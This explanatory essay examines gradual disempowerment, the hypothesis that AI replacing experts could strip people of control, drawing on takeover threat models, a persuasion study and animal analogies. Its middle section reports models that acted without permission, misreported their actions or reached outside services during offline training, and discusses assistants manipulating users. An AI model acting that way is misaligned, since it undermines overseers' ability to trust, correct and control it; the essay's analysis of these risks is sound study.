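# Could humans lose control of civilisation by being replaced in expert roles?

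## What would it mean to lose control without a takeover?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture because AI systems replace them, step by step, in the work that keeps those institutions running. This could happen without machines revolting or a faction seizing power. Researchers discuss it as an existential risk, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, although each step might be legal, sensible and even popular. Much of the argument depends on expert roles, such as senior official, manager, judge, engineer or scientist, in which a person's trained judgement shapes what an institution does.

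A licensing office that decides who may run a restaurant or a care home might start with a director and forty staff. In the first year, the director buys software that sorts applications. By the third year, the software drafts the decisions and a caseworker signs them. When inspectors retire, the director doesn't replace them, because the system has become better than they were at identifying risky premises. Around the seventh year, the lawyer who wrote the office's guidance takes another job, and the system writes it from then on. After ten years, the director is still there, the statute hasn't changed, and licences go out on the same letterhead, but applicants hear back in an hour instead of six weeks.

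The director's formal authority, meaning her right to decide as recognised by law, contract or office, has not changed. Effective control is the practical ability to set aims, to change or stop what an institution does, and to get the result one chose. Suppose she thinks the office is too lenient with care homes that have failed an inspection, and orders a stricter line. If refusals go up where she meant them to, and she has an independent way of finding that out, she is in control. Ten years of displacement (the replacement of people by AI systems in the work of a role, whether or not a person keeps the title) have not reduced her control. They may even have increased it, since forty caseworkers can be slow to carry out an order. But if her only evidence is a report that the same system writes, and nobody in the office could read a file and say whether the decision was right, she has formal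 authority but little effective control.

The fair comparison is with human offices as they are, where the people in charge constantly lose some control. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano concedes that in the short term the loss would look much like corporate lobbying, or the familiar difficulty of getting subordinates to do what their superiors want. He uses shareholders to illustrate where this might lead. They still own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded.

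Handing work over is fairly harmless if people can take it back. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating all their work to a collective system of 100 billion artificial employees, and he named two obstacles to undoing it. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them. Only the first obstacle arises in the licensing office, because the software does nothing to stop the director from replacing it. Her contract with the supplier may let her cancel at thirty days' notice, but that formal right is useful only if somebody can process applications on day thirty-one. If the old caseworkers have moved on and the college that trained them has closed, nobody can carry out her order to return the work to people.

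The director stands to lose administrative control, which covers allocating money, applying rules to cases, appointing people and drafting policy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gave the hypothesis its fullest statement, puts a good deal of weight on how rules are applied. Officials use their own discretion when they apply the law, and according to the paper, that discretion is one of the things that tie a state to the people it governs.

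Scientific control is the ability to choose which questions to study, judge whether results hold up, and decide how to use them. The licensing office relies on it every day. People chose which food additives to test, judged the tests convincing, and set the limit that the office now enforces. Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on the economy, culture and states, and mention research only as a field where a similar argument could apply, so their paper leaves the scientific part of the question largely open.

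### Takeovers, coups and slow replacement

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power against the will of the people who are supposed to direct them. Kulveit and colleagues describe the usual scenarios as involving a sudden jump in capability or a coordinated betrayal. On their account, gradual disempowerment requires neither and could proceed while each AI system follows its local instructions, because the harm comes from the combined effect of all the replacements.

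A seizure of power by a few people using AI is another distinct case, because someone stays in effective control. If the minister quietly had the licensing system refuse applications from political opponents, the system would be working as the minister intended, and the objection would be to the minister's conduct. Kulveit and colleagues note that debate about AI and power has often centred on this kind of concentration. Their own concern is that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems at the expense of people in general, until high-level decisions lose their connection to citizens and even to politicians. A rough test for telling the cases apart is whether any person or group could still change course on purpose. After a coup some people could, though not the people who should hold power. Each danger can also worsen the other. For example, an office without caseworkers has no one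 who might refuse the minister's order.

A gradual loss of control could still be followed by a takeover, and researchers disagree about how soon. In the comments under Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its mild phrasing hid the end state, in which AI systems hold the means of coercive force, however they got them. Christiano largely agreed. He expected a machine takeover to follow the slow loss quite soon, perhaps within a year or so, because he thought AI progress would be extremely fast by then. He had described the earlier stage because it was the last one at which people could still have done something. His median expectation, however, was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman doubted that the intermediate stage would last at all. He thought people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to repair the damage or go on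 to lose nearly everything.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses by the pace at which catastrophe unfolds. On the decisive hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse." Her example is set in 2040, after years in which manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic upheaval and infringements of rights have made one another worse.

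Accumulative risk sounds like another name for gradual disempowerment, but it ends in a collapse, and the licensing office never collapses. A piece of bookkeeping in Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, makes the difference exact. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Let $E$ be the event that at least one of three permanent outcomes occurs: human extinction, irreversible collapse, or permanent disempowerment. Then

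$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^c)$$

where $C^c$ means that no such catastrophe happens. Kasirzadeh's collapse belongs to the first term. Gradual disempowerment can arrive entirely through the second, with the lights on and the shops full. The equation gives no estimate of either term. It does stop anyone from leaving out the second one without claiming that its probability is zero.

### How much people would lose, and whether they could get it back

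Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of national income, which has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, falls towards zero, and people live on investments or state payments instead. The shift is easy to miss because the economy is growing fast. Government might look better than it does now, with less crime and less petty corruption. Elections continue, but elected politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. The paper compares the position of human culture to that of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and inter-tribal ties have in some ways flourished with modern tools even as their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

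Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer meet even their basic needs. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive. Some goods could stay plentiful, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, an example the paper gives. People might also live under laws they could not follow without a machine to explain them.

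Both descriptions are conjecture, and the absolute version requires more assumptions. People who live comfortably on investments or public payments still have a claim on what the economy produces, so they would go hungry only if they also lost that claim. With relative disempowerment, the difficulty is judging how bad it would be. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. Sienicki and Sienicki are more guarded, saying that whether a loss of influence counts as existential depends partly on value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent. A restaurant owner who never had any say in how the licensing office worked, and who now gets an answer within the hour, might reasonably doubt that she has lost anything.

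Sienicki and Sienicki define a surviving humanity as permanently disempowered when people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have permanently lost the realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on machines, temporary delegation and interruptions of control that eventually end do not meet this definition. Meaningful influence requires that people can, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI systems operate. They do not have to supervise every action or understand every component.

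The authors keep the two conditions apart with two quantities. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much effective influence people have at time $t$; it is a shorthand, with no calibrated scale behind it. The other quantity is a probability,

$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^c \mid F)$$

where $F$ is some hazardous process, such as mass delegation to AI systems, and $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of meaningful influence. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is thus the chance that people keep their influence or win it back, given that the process is under way.

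Applied to the licensing office alone in its tenth year, $H$ might be close to zero while $Q$ is close to one, because the ministry could hire and train a new staff in eighteen months. A single office can hardly meet the second condition while other offices, courts and colleges still employ people who know the work. The hypothesis requires such people to become scarce almost everywhere and remain so. Evidence that people have lost influence, even for a long time, does not establish this, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence needs separate support.

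### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than computers. Samuel Butler wrote in his letter *Darwin among the Machines* (*The Press*, Christchurch, New Zealand, 13 June 1863) that people were becoming more subservient to machines "day by day" and would end up being to machines what the horse and the dog are to man. He added that if destroying the machines had already become impossible, the servitude had already begun. Turing spoke in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (a 1951 lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester) of intellectuals afraid for their jobs, and he expected machines to take control at some stage, citing Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Christiano asked in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014) how 7 billion people could manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, though he called this part of his essay speculative and thought coordination might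 well prevent the outcome. His *What failure looks like* (2019) described human control over the levers of power becoming "less and less effective." Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the reasoning in five steps in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024). In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues extended it to whole societies, arguing that institutions have served people largely because they could not run without people.

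## How does the argument run, and which steps are weakest?

Grace, Young and Hart start with driving. Human control of a car may soon become a disadvantage and a rarity, and the same could then happen wherever people now use their judgement. As AI Impacts presents it, the argument has five steps:

1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. Most decisions in which competence matters therefore go to AI systems.
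3. AI systems can often take further decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they decide well enough to manipulate the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a shorter version that leaves out manipulation and claims only that the future would probably be bad. The argument doesn't need manipulation if people voluntarily hand over everything important. But if the director of the licensing office lets software handle the applications and keeps policy, appointments and the budget for herself, manipulation could defeat that precaution.

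The weakest step is the inference that whoever makes most decisions also controls the future. This isn't true by definition, although it sounds as if it is. People can also dispute whether a future outside human control must be bad, though the answer depends on values as much as on institutions.

### Better, cheaper or faster

According to AI Impacts, the argument may work whether AI systems think better than humans, cost less or work faster. Each advantage would move decisions in a different way.

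If the advantage is quality, an organisation hands over a decision once it can see that the machine decides better. That is easiest where somebody can mark the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports 98 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6 per cent on a test of carrying out tasks on a computer. These are the company's own figures, and both tests have right answers. Nobody can mark a decision about whether a care home that failed two inspections should stay open in the same way, because part of the question is how much risk to accept to spare the residents a move. The second step also applies only to decisions where competence matters, and people may want a human juror for reasons that have little to do with how well jurors decide.

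The version of the argument based on low cost requires less capable AI, since a system that decides slightly worse than a caseworker may still get the work if it costs a hundredth as much. Low cost also leads to decisions that nobody made before. Suppose people in the licensing office decide 10,000 applications a year, and the office then installs software that checks the refrigerator readings of 5,000 restaurants every night and decides whether to send each one a warning. The software adds about 1.8 million decisions a year. The human share of the office's decisions drops from 100 per cent to about half of one per cent, although people still decide every application. AI systems could therefore easily end up making "most decisions" without any change in who controls the office.

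When a decision must be made very quickly, an organisation may have no real choice about replacing its experts. If a bank has half a second to block a fraudulent payment, even an excellent fraud officer is too slow. AI Impacts also makes a separate argument about speed, that events could move too fast for people to make a considered choice. It gives two replies. AI may not make change that rapid, and it could also help people take part faster. The second reply seems right for reading and drafting, since software could summarise ten thousand consultation responses overnight. It is less convincing for a jury or a parliament, whose members need time to argue with one another and change their minds. Still, many expert decisions, such as whether to license a care home, can wait a week unless a competitor or an adversary forces a faster one.

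### Decisions nobody handed over

AI systems could gain control over decisions by influencing the people they advise. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2024 imagined personal assistants that manipulate their users emotionally and feed them biased information. Users would delegate more and more to the assistants, until the assistants effectively controlled large corporations. This is conjecture, but evidence from 2026 bears on two of the abilities it would require: changing people's minds and acting without permission.

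Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the first of these. Their preprint, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, covers four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader, typically for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

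AI models moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had each been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

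The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. It then did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The result therefore supports the version of the argument based on the AI's speed more than the version based on the quality of its answers.

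In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI model or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. By then the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

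It is unclear how much of this applies to a licensing office. The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the study measures how well it can do so but not whether it would try without being told. The participants were also chatting with strangers and had little at stake. A director might be harder to persuade because she has colleagues to ask, or easier because she deals with the same system every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The fading of the effect is less reassuring than it looks, because a refusal she signs while persuaded takes effect even if she later changes her mind.

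The finding about accuracy probably matters most for institutions. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A director who receives a briefing of forty claims and has no staff to check them is in a similar position. But she can insist on a single page and take two days to consider it. If the experiment is any guide, that would reduce the system's persuasiveness, but only to that of a very good human advocate.

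A system can also take over a decision by acting without asking. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the company's researchers found in testing that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times giving an inaccurate account of what it had or hadn't done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to slacken when a task got hard. In deciding to shelve the model, OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

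The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had looked much better. When OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target on difficult or impossible tasks, it did so in 0 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. A perfect score for one version evidently did not guarantee that the next would meet the company's standard.

This case is closer to the third step than the persuasion study is, because nobody had asked the model to overstep. In the licensing office, the equivalent would be the director asking a system to draft a refusal, and the system sending the letter and recording that she had approved it. The false record would do more damage than the letter, since she relies on such records to notice mistakes. But the press accounts describe only a model overreaching to finish a user's task, which is very different from building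 up influence over an institution. They also give no rates, so it is hard to judge how often the model misbehaved.

OpenAI's staff caught the problem and held the model back, so people stayed in control in that case. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. An incident on 20 September with a different OpenAI model went less smoothly. Mint reports that an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Most licensing offices would have no such monitoring system and no team to act on its alarms, so they would depend on their supplier's.

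### Making decisions and controlling outcomes

A flight computer makes thousands of decisions a minute, but the airline chooses the destination. If the airline moves Tuesday's flight from Lisbon to Madrid, the computer's decisions change to suit and the passengers get off in Madrid. The people who can redirect the flight keep effective control, even though the computer makes far more decisions.

AI Impacts lists a broader objection of this kind against its own argument. People already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks and makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes, and this doesn't generally seem to have disempowered them. Decades of experience support the objection. An accountant, for example, still controls her firm even though her spreadsheet does arithmetic far faster than she can.

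The natural reply is that spreadsheets and flight computers never set aims, chose staff or reported on their own work to the people overseeing them. The airline's software could also propose which cities to serve, pick the managers and write the quarterly report that the board uses to judge the airline's performance. The board would still choose the destinations, but only by approving a list. If the list were bad, the board would have to learn this from the report or from managers the software had picked.

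That reply shows why past experience may be a poor guide, but it doesn't show that the board has lost control. Boards have long delegated all of these tasks to human chief executives, and they still dismiss some of them. They can do so because they have auditors, rival candidates and people who know the business but don't owe their jobs to the chief executive. The software would be a new problem if it also replaced those people, or if they came to rely on it for what they know.

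Competition might keep such outsiders available. AI Impacts points out that people avoid being overpowered by companies, even though companies are more competent than individuals. Users could likewise keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for business. This should work where customers can judge the result, as they can when a parcel fails to arrive. It works less well for advice that the customer can't assess even afterwards. AI Impacts quotes an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Interviews, trial periods and references may not tell him which applicants care about his interests and which are only good at seeming to, and having more applicants wouldn't solve this. The licensing director is somewhat better placed than Cotra's boy, who has no adult allies, because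 the director can turn to a ministry, courts and newspapers, at least for as long as people in them can judge the work.

### Whether people lose what AI systems gain

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the quickest case for thinking people must lose power if AI systems become powerful confuses two meanings of the word. Power over people is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power to do things is the ability to carry out a wide range of actions. Anyone who gains illegitimate power over others disempowers them by definition. But one person can gain power to do things without others losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer can do more because she becomes rich, and her patients can do more because they are well. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it helps with almost any goal.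 This reason concerns power to do things, so it doesn't follow that people would have less.

The philosopher Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could be worse placed. They could be dominated (subject to illegitimate power), incapacitated (unable to build a good life for themselves), or disenfranchised, meaning that humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops. The argument from expert roles is mainly about disenfranchisement, which can happen to people who live well. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them.

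His definition also helps answer the common objection that humanity never controlled its future, since nobody steered the industrial revolution as a whole. Bales counts influence as human whether it comes from a democratic vote or the whims of a single dictator. People can therefore be disenfranchised even if they never acted as one body, as long as human choices once shaped events and no longer do.

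Bales needs further claims about powerful AI systems and their circumstances to conclude that people would be disempowered. The most important is that some systems have goals so large and long-lasting that no amount of resources would satisfy them. The case is stronger if force would serve the systems better than trade, and if at some stage they could overpower people but still wanted human labour or feared human resistance. He considers the existing arguments for the most extreme claims speculative and the matter unsettled.

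He writes about takeover and explicitly sets aside the case in which AI makes the world too complex for people to shape. Some of his conditions matter less when replacement is gradual, since nobody has to overpower a director who willingly hands over the work. He also mentions, but doesn't explore, the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to. The argument from expert roles requires something close to this, which his paper neither supports nor refutes.

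The cancer example doesn't fit positions in an institution well, because everyone's abilities can grow at once, but the director and the software can't both have the final say on the same licence. When the software gets the final say, a person loses it. But people in general may not have lost anything if that person was a caseworker who ignored the director's instructions.

The argument therefore works only if the decisions that pass to AI are the ones that govern other decisions, such as what the office is for, whom it appoints and what counts as a good result. In the licensing office, the important change would come around the seventh year, when the system begins to write the guidance. Its sorting of applications in the first year would matter much less. People must also be unable to reverse the change, and the results must come to harm them. If the system wrote the guidance permanently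 but always as the public wished, people would have less say but perhaps be no worse off. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this could last once institutions can run without people.

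## What does the comparison with animals and pets show?

Humans make decisions that affect gorillas, cattle and dogs without consulting them. Several writers on AI think people could end up in a similar position. Grace, Young and Hart lay out the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). They argue that humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. When humans and animals want the same land, for example, the humans usually get it. On this argument, if AI systems surpass people in those abilities, people will lose control over the future, and the future will lose most of its value.

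Butler made an early version of this comparison in 1863, using the horse and the dog. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. He restated the problem in *If We Succeed* (2022): intelligence gives people power over other species, and people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, as a farmer can with a field of cows.

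The name "second species argument" comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo specifies which abilities matter more exactly than most, since a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and controls nothing, as AI Impacts points out in its list of objections. He focuses on the tasks by which people maintain and exert their control, many of which are the daily work of expert roles. He adds that the AI systems would have to be autonomous agents with large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, which the comparison with animals can't show.

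Even people who like the comparison don't claim it proves much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces it to a single premise, that advanced AI would be like a second, more powerful species, and the conclusion "That's scary." He finds it useful when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, but calls it "very far from airtight logic."

### How animals fare under human control

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by researchers at the Weizmann Institute, Ben-Gurion University and Caltech, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute's summary of the work puts wild mammals, on land and at sea, at 60 million tonnes.

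Wild mammals' share of total mammal weight fell from about half to about 5 per cent. The magazine Nautilus reports that domesticated animals now weigh ten times as much as wild mammals. At that ratio, domesticated animals would make up a little over half of the total and people about two-fifths. The imbalance is greater on land, because whales and other sea mammals make up much of the remaining wild weight. The Weizmann Institute's *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023) reports that domesticated mammals outweigh wild land mammals thirty to one.

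The total weight of wild mammals shrank by about 70 per cent. Even if it had stayed at 200 million tonnes, their share of all mammal weight would have dropped to about 15 per cent, because the weight of humans and livestock grew. The decline in wild mammals began long before industry. Our World in Data estimates that their biomass has fallen by roughly 85 per cent over the past 100,000 years, while the total for all mammals has risen a great deal. Hunters killed many of these animals on purpose, but a farmer who clears a forest for pasture usually has nothing against the animals in it. He wants the land and doesn't consider what happens to them.

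The total weight of domesticated mammals has grown by about 400 per cent since 1850, but weight has little to do with influence. A dairy farmer decides when a cow mates, where she is kept and when she dies. There are so many cows because they are useful, and their usefulness gives the farmer a reason to keep them healthy for as long as that is profitable.

Working horses in the United States lost that protection. They pulled ploughs, wagons and streetcars until engines could do the work more cheaply. Their numbers then collapsed within a few decades in the first half of the twentieth century, without anyone having to turn against them. Farmers who bought tractors sold their horses, often for slaughter, and didn't breed replacements. Most of the horses Americans keep today are for riding, racing or company.

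Pets depend on their owners' affection. A well-loved dog eats regularly, sleeps indoors and may see a vet sooner than its owner would see a doctor. Its owners also decide whether it may go out, whether it will ever have puppies, and when it is ill enough to be put down. The dog has almost no influence over these decisions, though its owners usually make them with its welfare in mind, and sometimes with great distress.

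The law also protects some animals. Many countries forbid cruelty to pets, and a gorilla in a national park has some protection from hunters and from farmers who want the land. But people write and enforce those laws, and a government that needs the land can redraw the park's boundaries. The gorilla cannot sue, so it depends on some humans being willing to act for it against others.

### Which animal would a displaced expert resemble?

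Suppose the licensing office dismisses an inspector at forty-five instead of waiting for her to retire. Her position is most like the working horse's on the day she is dismissed. The office employed her because she could walk into a kitchen and tell that something was wrong. Software now detects problems better from refrigerator readings and supplier records, so she loses her job even though nobody wishes her harm.

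The comparison is weaker after the work ends. A horse's owner paid for its hay and decided whether it would have foals, so a horse without work had little else to keep it alive. The inspector has savings and a pension, and her employer never decided how many children she could have. She can train for another job, vote for a party that promises to tax the software, or join other inspectors and sue. She can also own shares in the firm that replaced her.

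All of these protections are claims on other people and institutions. If only inspectors lose their work, plenty of other people can still honour those claims. But if AI systems replace nearly every kind of expert, and run the pension fund, draft the tax law and advise the court, her comfort depends on how those systems treat someone whose work they don't need. She would then be less like the horse and more like the pet, because she might live very well but couldn't enforce the terms she lived on.

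A pet does well because its owner is fond of it, and people could easily misjudge whether AI systems were fond of them. Carlsmith gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, filming them, petting them and talking of his love for them. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site thought Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in costumes. Carlsmith warns that AI systems really will wear human costumes, because developers train them to seem human, and that the systems may also have incentives to appear more attached to people than they are. He also thinks some may be fellow creatures who deserve care, so people shouldn't see them only as threats, and he expects even confident people to be confused about what they are dealing with.

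Being useful to AI might protect people better than being liked by it. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligent system would have reason to preserve humanity because it could not maintain itself without people, who supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. They compared AI's dependence on people to people's dependence on oxygen-producing plants. They thought mutual benefit was much more likely than competition, at least until machines can run everything from mines to chip factories. They expected such automation to take a long time, with people able to intervene at each major step.

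They were responding to the fear of human extinction, and the point is a good reply to it, but it helps much less with the question of control. People depend completely on plants and so grow wheat over vast areas, but wheat has no influence on what people do. The staff of a power station have more influence than wheat because they know that others need them and they can refuse to work. They keep that advantage only while they do the work, or could still do it.

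### Where the comparison breaks down

Biology supports the argument less than one might expect. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* observes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that they have dominated beetles. Richards and colleagues add that less intelligent species have often caused the extinction of more intelligent ones. Their example is the rapid spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, which changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species. They also reject the idea that species form a hierarchy, because species depend on one another in a web with no top or bottom.

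These examples show that the cleverer species does not always win. A defender of the argument could still rely on the single case of humans, who can control elephants and, with more trouble, beetles, but the argument would then depend on why humans became dominant. One person alone in a forest with a gorilla would not obviously be able to control it, and AI Impacts raises the possibility that human dominance comes more from culture than from individual brainpower. Culture here means people's ability to communicate and to store what they know in writing and tools.

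If human power lies in shared knowledge and organisation, as this objection holds, then it lies largely in laboratories, courts, ministries and firms. AI systems could acquire it by taking over the work done there, without needing to outwit anyone. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AI systems to matter a good deal on the way to superintelligence. The appeal to culture therefore weakens the claim that a single brilliant machine would dominate people, but it makes it more important who fills the expert roles.

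Relations between states may be a better guide than relations between species. AI Impacts notes that powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones but do not wipe them out, and that most colonised countries eventually regained their independence. Unlike gorillas, many colonised peoples had their own judges, officials and rulers, and lost those posts to outsiders. Their history is encouraging about survival, with terrible exceptions, and suggests that a loss of control can be reversed, though this can take generations. But colonial governments relied on local clerks, soldiers, farmers and taxpayers, who could withdraw their cooperation, and a population whose work nobody needed could not exert pressure in this way.

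The largest difference is that people are building the AI systems. Edoardo Campanella (2024) describes the gorilla problem, in which the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by pure chance around ten million years ago. They had no plans for their descendants and no way to shape them. Developers, however, choose what to train an AI system for, test it and decide whether to release it. Carlsmith concedes that the popular comparison with arriving aliens differs in the same way, because people get to build the AI systems.

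Building something doesn't guarantee control over it. Russell thinks the danger comes from the objectives people put into machines, because people can't specify what they want completely and correctly. He compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the last wish is always to undo the first two. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Gorillas never had the chance to shape humans in this way, so if his proposal works, the comparison between gorillas and people fails in its most important respect.

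People can also switch AI systems off. In a 2015 talk quoted by AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had never flicked the off switch to humanity. He answered that humans are intelligent adversaries who anticipate threats, and he expected a superintelligent machine to do the same. But an off switch can be hard to use even without an adversary. The director of the licensing office can switch the software off whenever she likes, but applications will then pile up.

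Her case shows a limit of the comparison, because animals have never run human institutions. Even working horses, which did lose their jobs, had never decided what to haul or where. Animals can therefore illustrate how life might go for people after they lose control, but not how people who hold the offices, own the property and write the instructions would come to lose it. For that, AI Impacts uses Henry VI of England, a child king who had official power but was far less competent than his advisers. A child king resembles the director much more closely than a gorilla does, because he signs documents that the people around him understand better than he does.

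### Would the life of a well-kept pet be so bad?

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak seemed quite pleased with the idea in 2015, when he said that people would want to be "the family pet." In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck explains why it matters which view is right. Most people will board a plane despite a small chance of a crash, because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Luck treats the pet's life as the possible best case and asks whether it is more like the safe arrival or the hijacking.

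For Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, it is the hijacking. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the interests and opinions of the weaker. The capacity to interfere counts as domination even if no one uses it. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only because the rider allows it, so it isn't free. Sparrow argues that a pet with a kind owner is unfree in the same way.

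Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might escape the charge. It might interfere only for people's good, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might ask people what they want and listen to the answer. That would be better, but citizens are free under a government because they can also contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. Designers might make sure that it never wanted to harm people, but people would then be safe only because of what it happened to want. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that designers could impose such a limit. If designers did manage to fix its motives permanently, they might build in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

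Sparrow's argument assumes a machine that can defeat every attempt to restrain it. The slow replacement of human experts might leave people dominated even without such a machine. A restaurant owner who loses her licence can appeal, go to court, talk to a newspaper and vote against the minister. If software made the decision, she is no less free than before, provided that somebody in the court can still read the file and overrule it. She becomes less free when the people hearing her appeal can only check the decision by consulting the same system. Some people might even gain. Sparrow observes that many women and employees already know what it is like to live at the whim of someone more powerful, and a worker with a spiteful manager might reasonably prefer software that follows published rules.

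Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this settles the matter. He applies Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in human choices, and people could not overthrow him either, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God does not exist. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, hope that he does exist. Luck concludes that they should give up the demand to be as free as possible.

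Luck then imagines a future in which technology has made humanity decadent and fearful, and people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. If their AI can't act against human interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. Luck thinks it would be better if the AI could act against those interests and stopped them, even though it would then dominate people. He also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some degree because children need care and intimacy that would otherwise be impossible.

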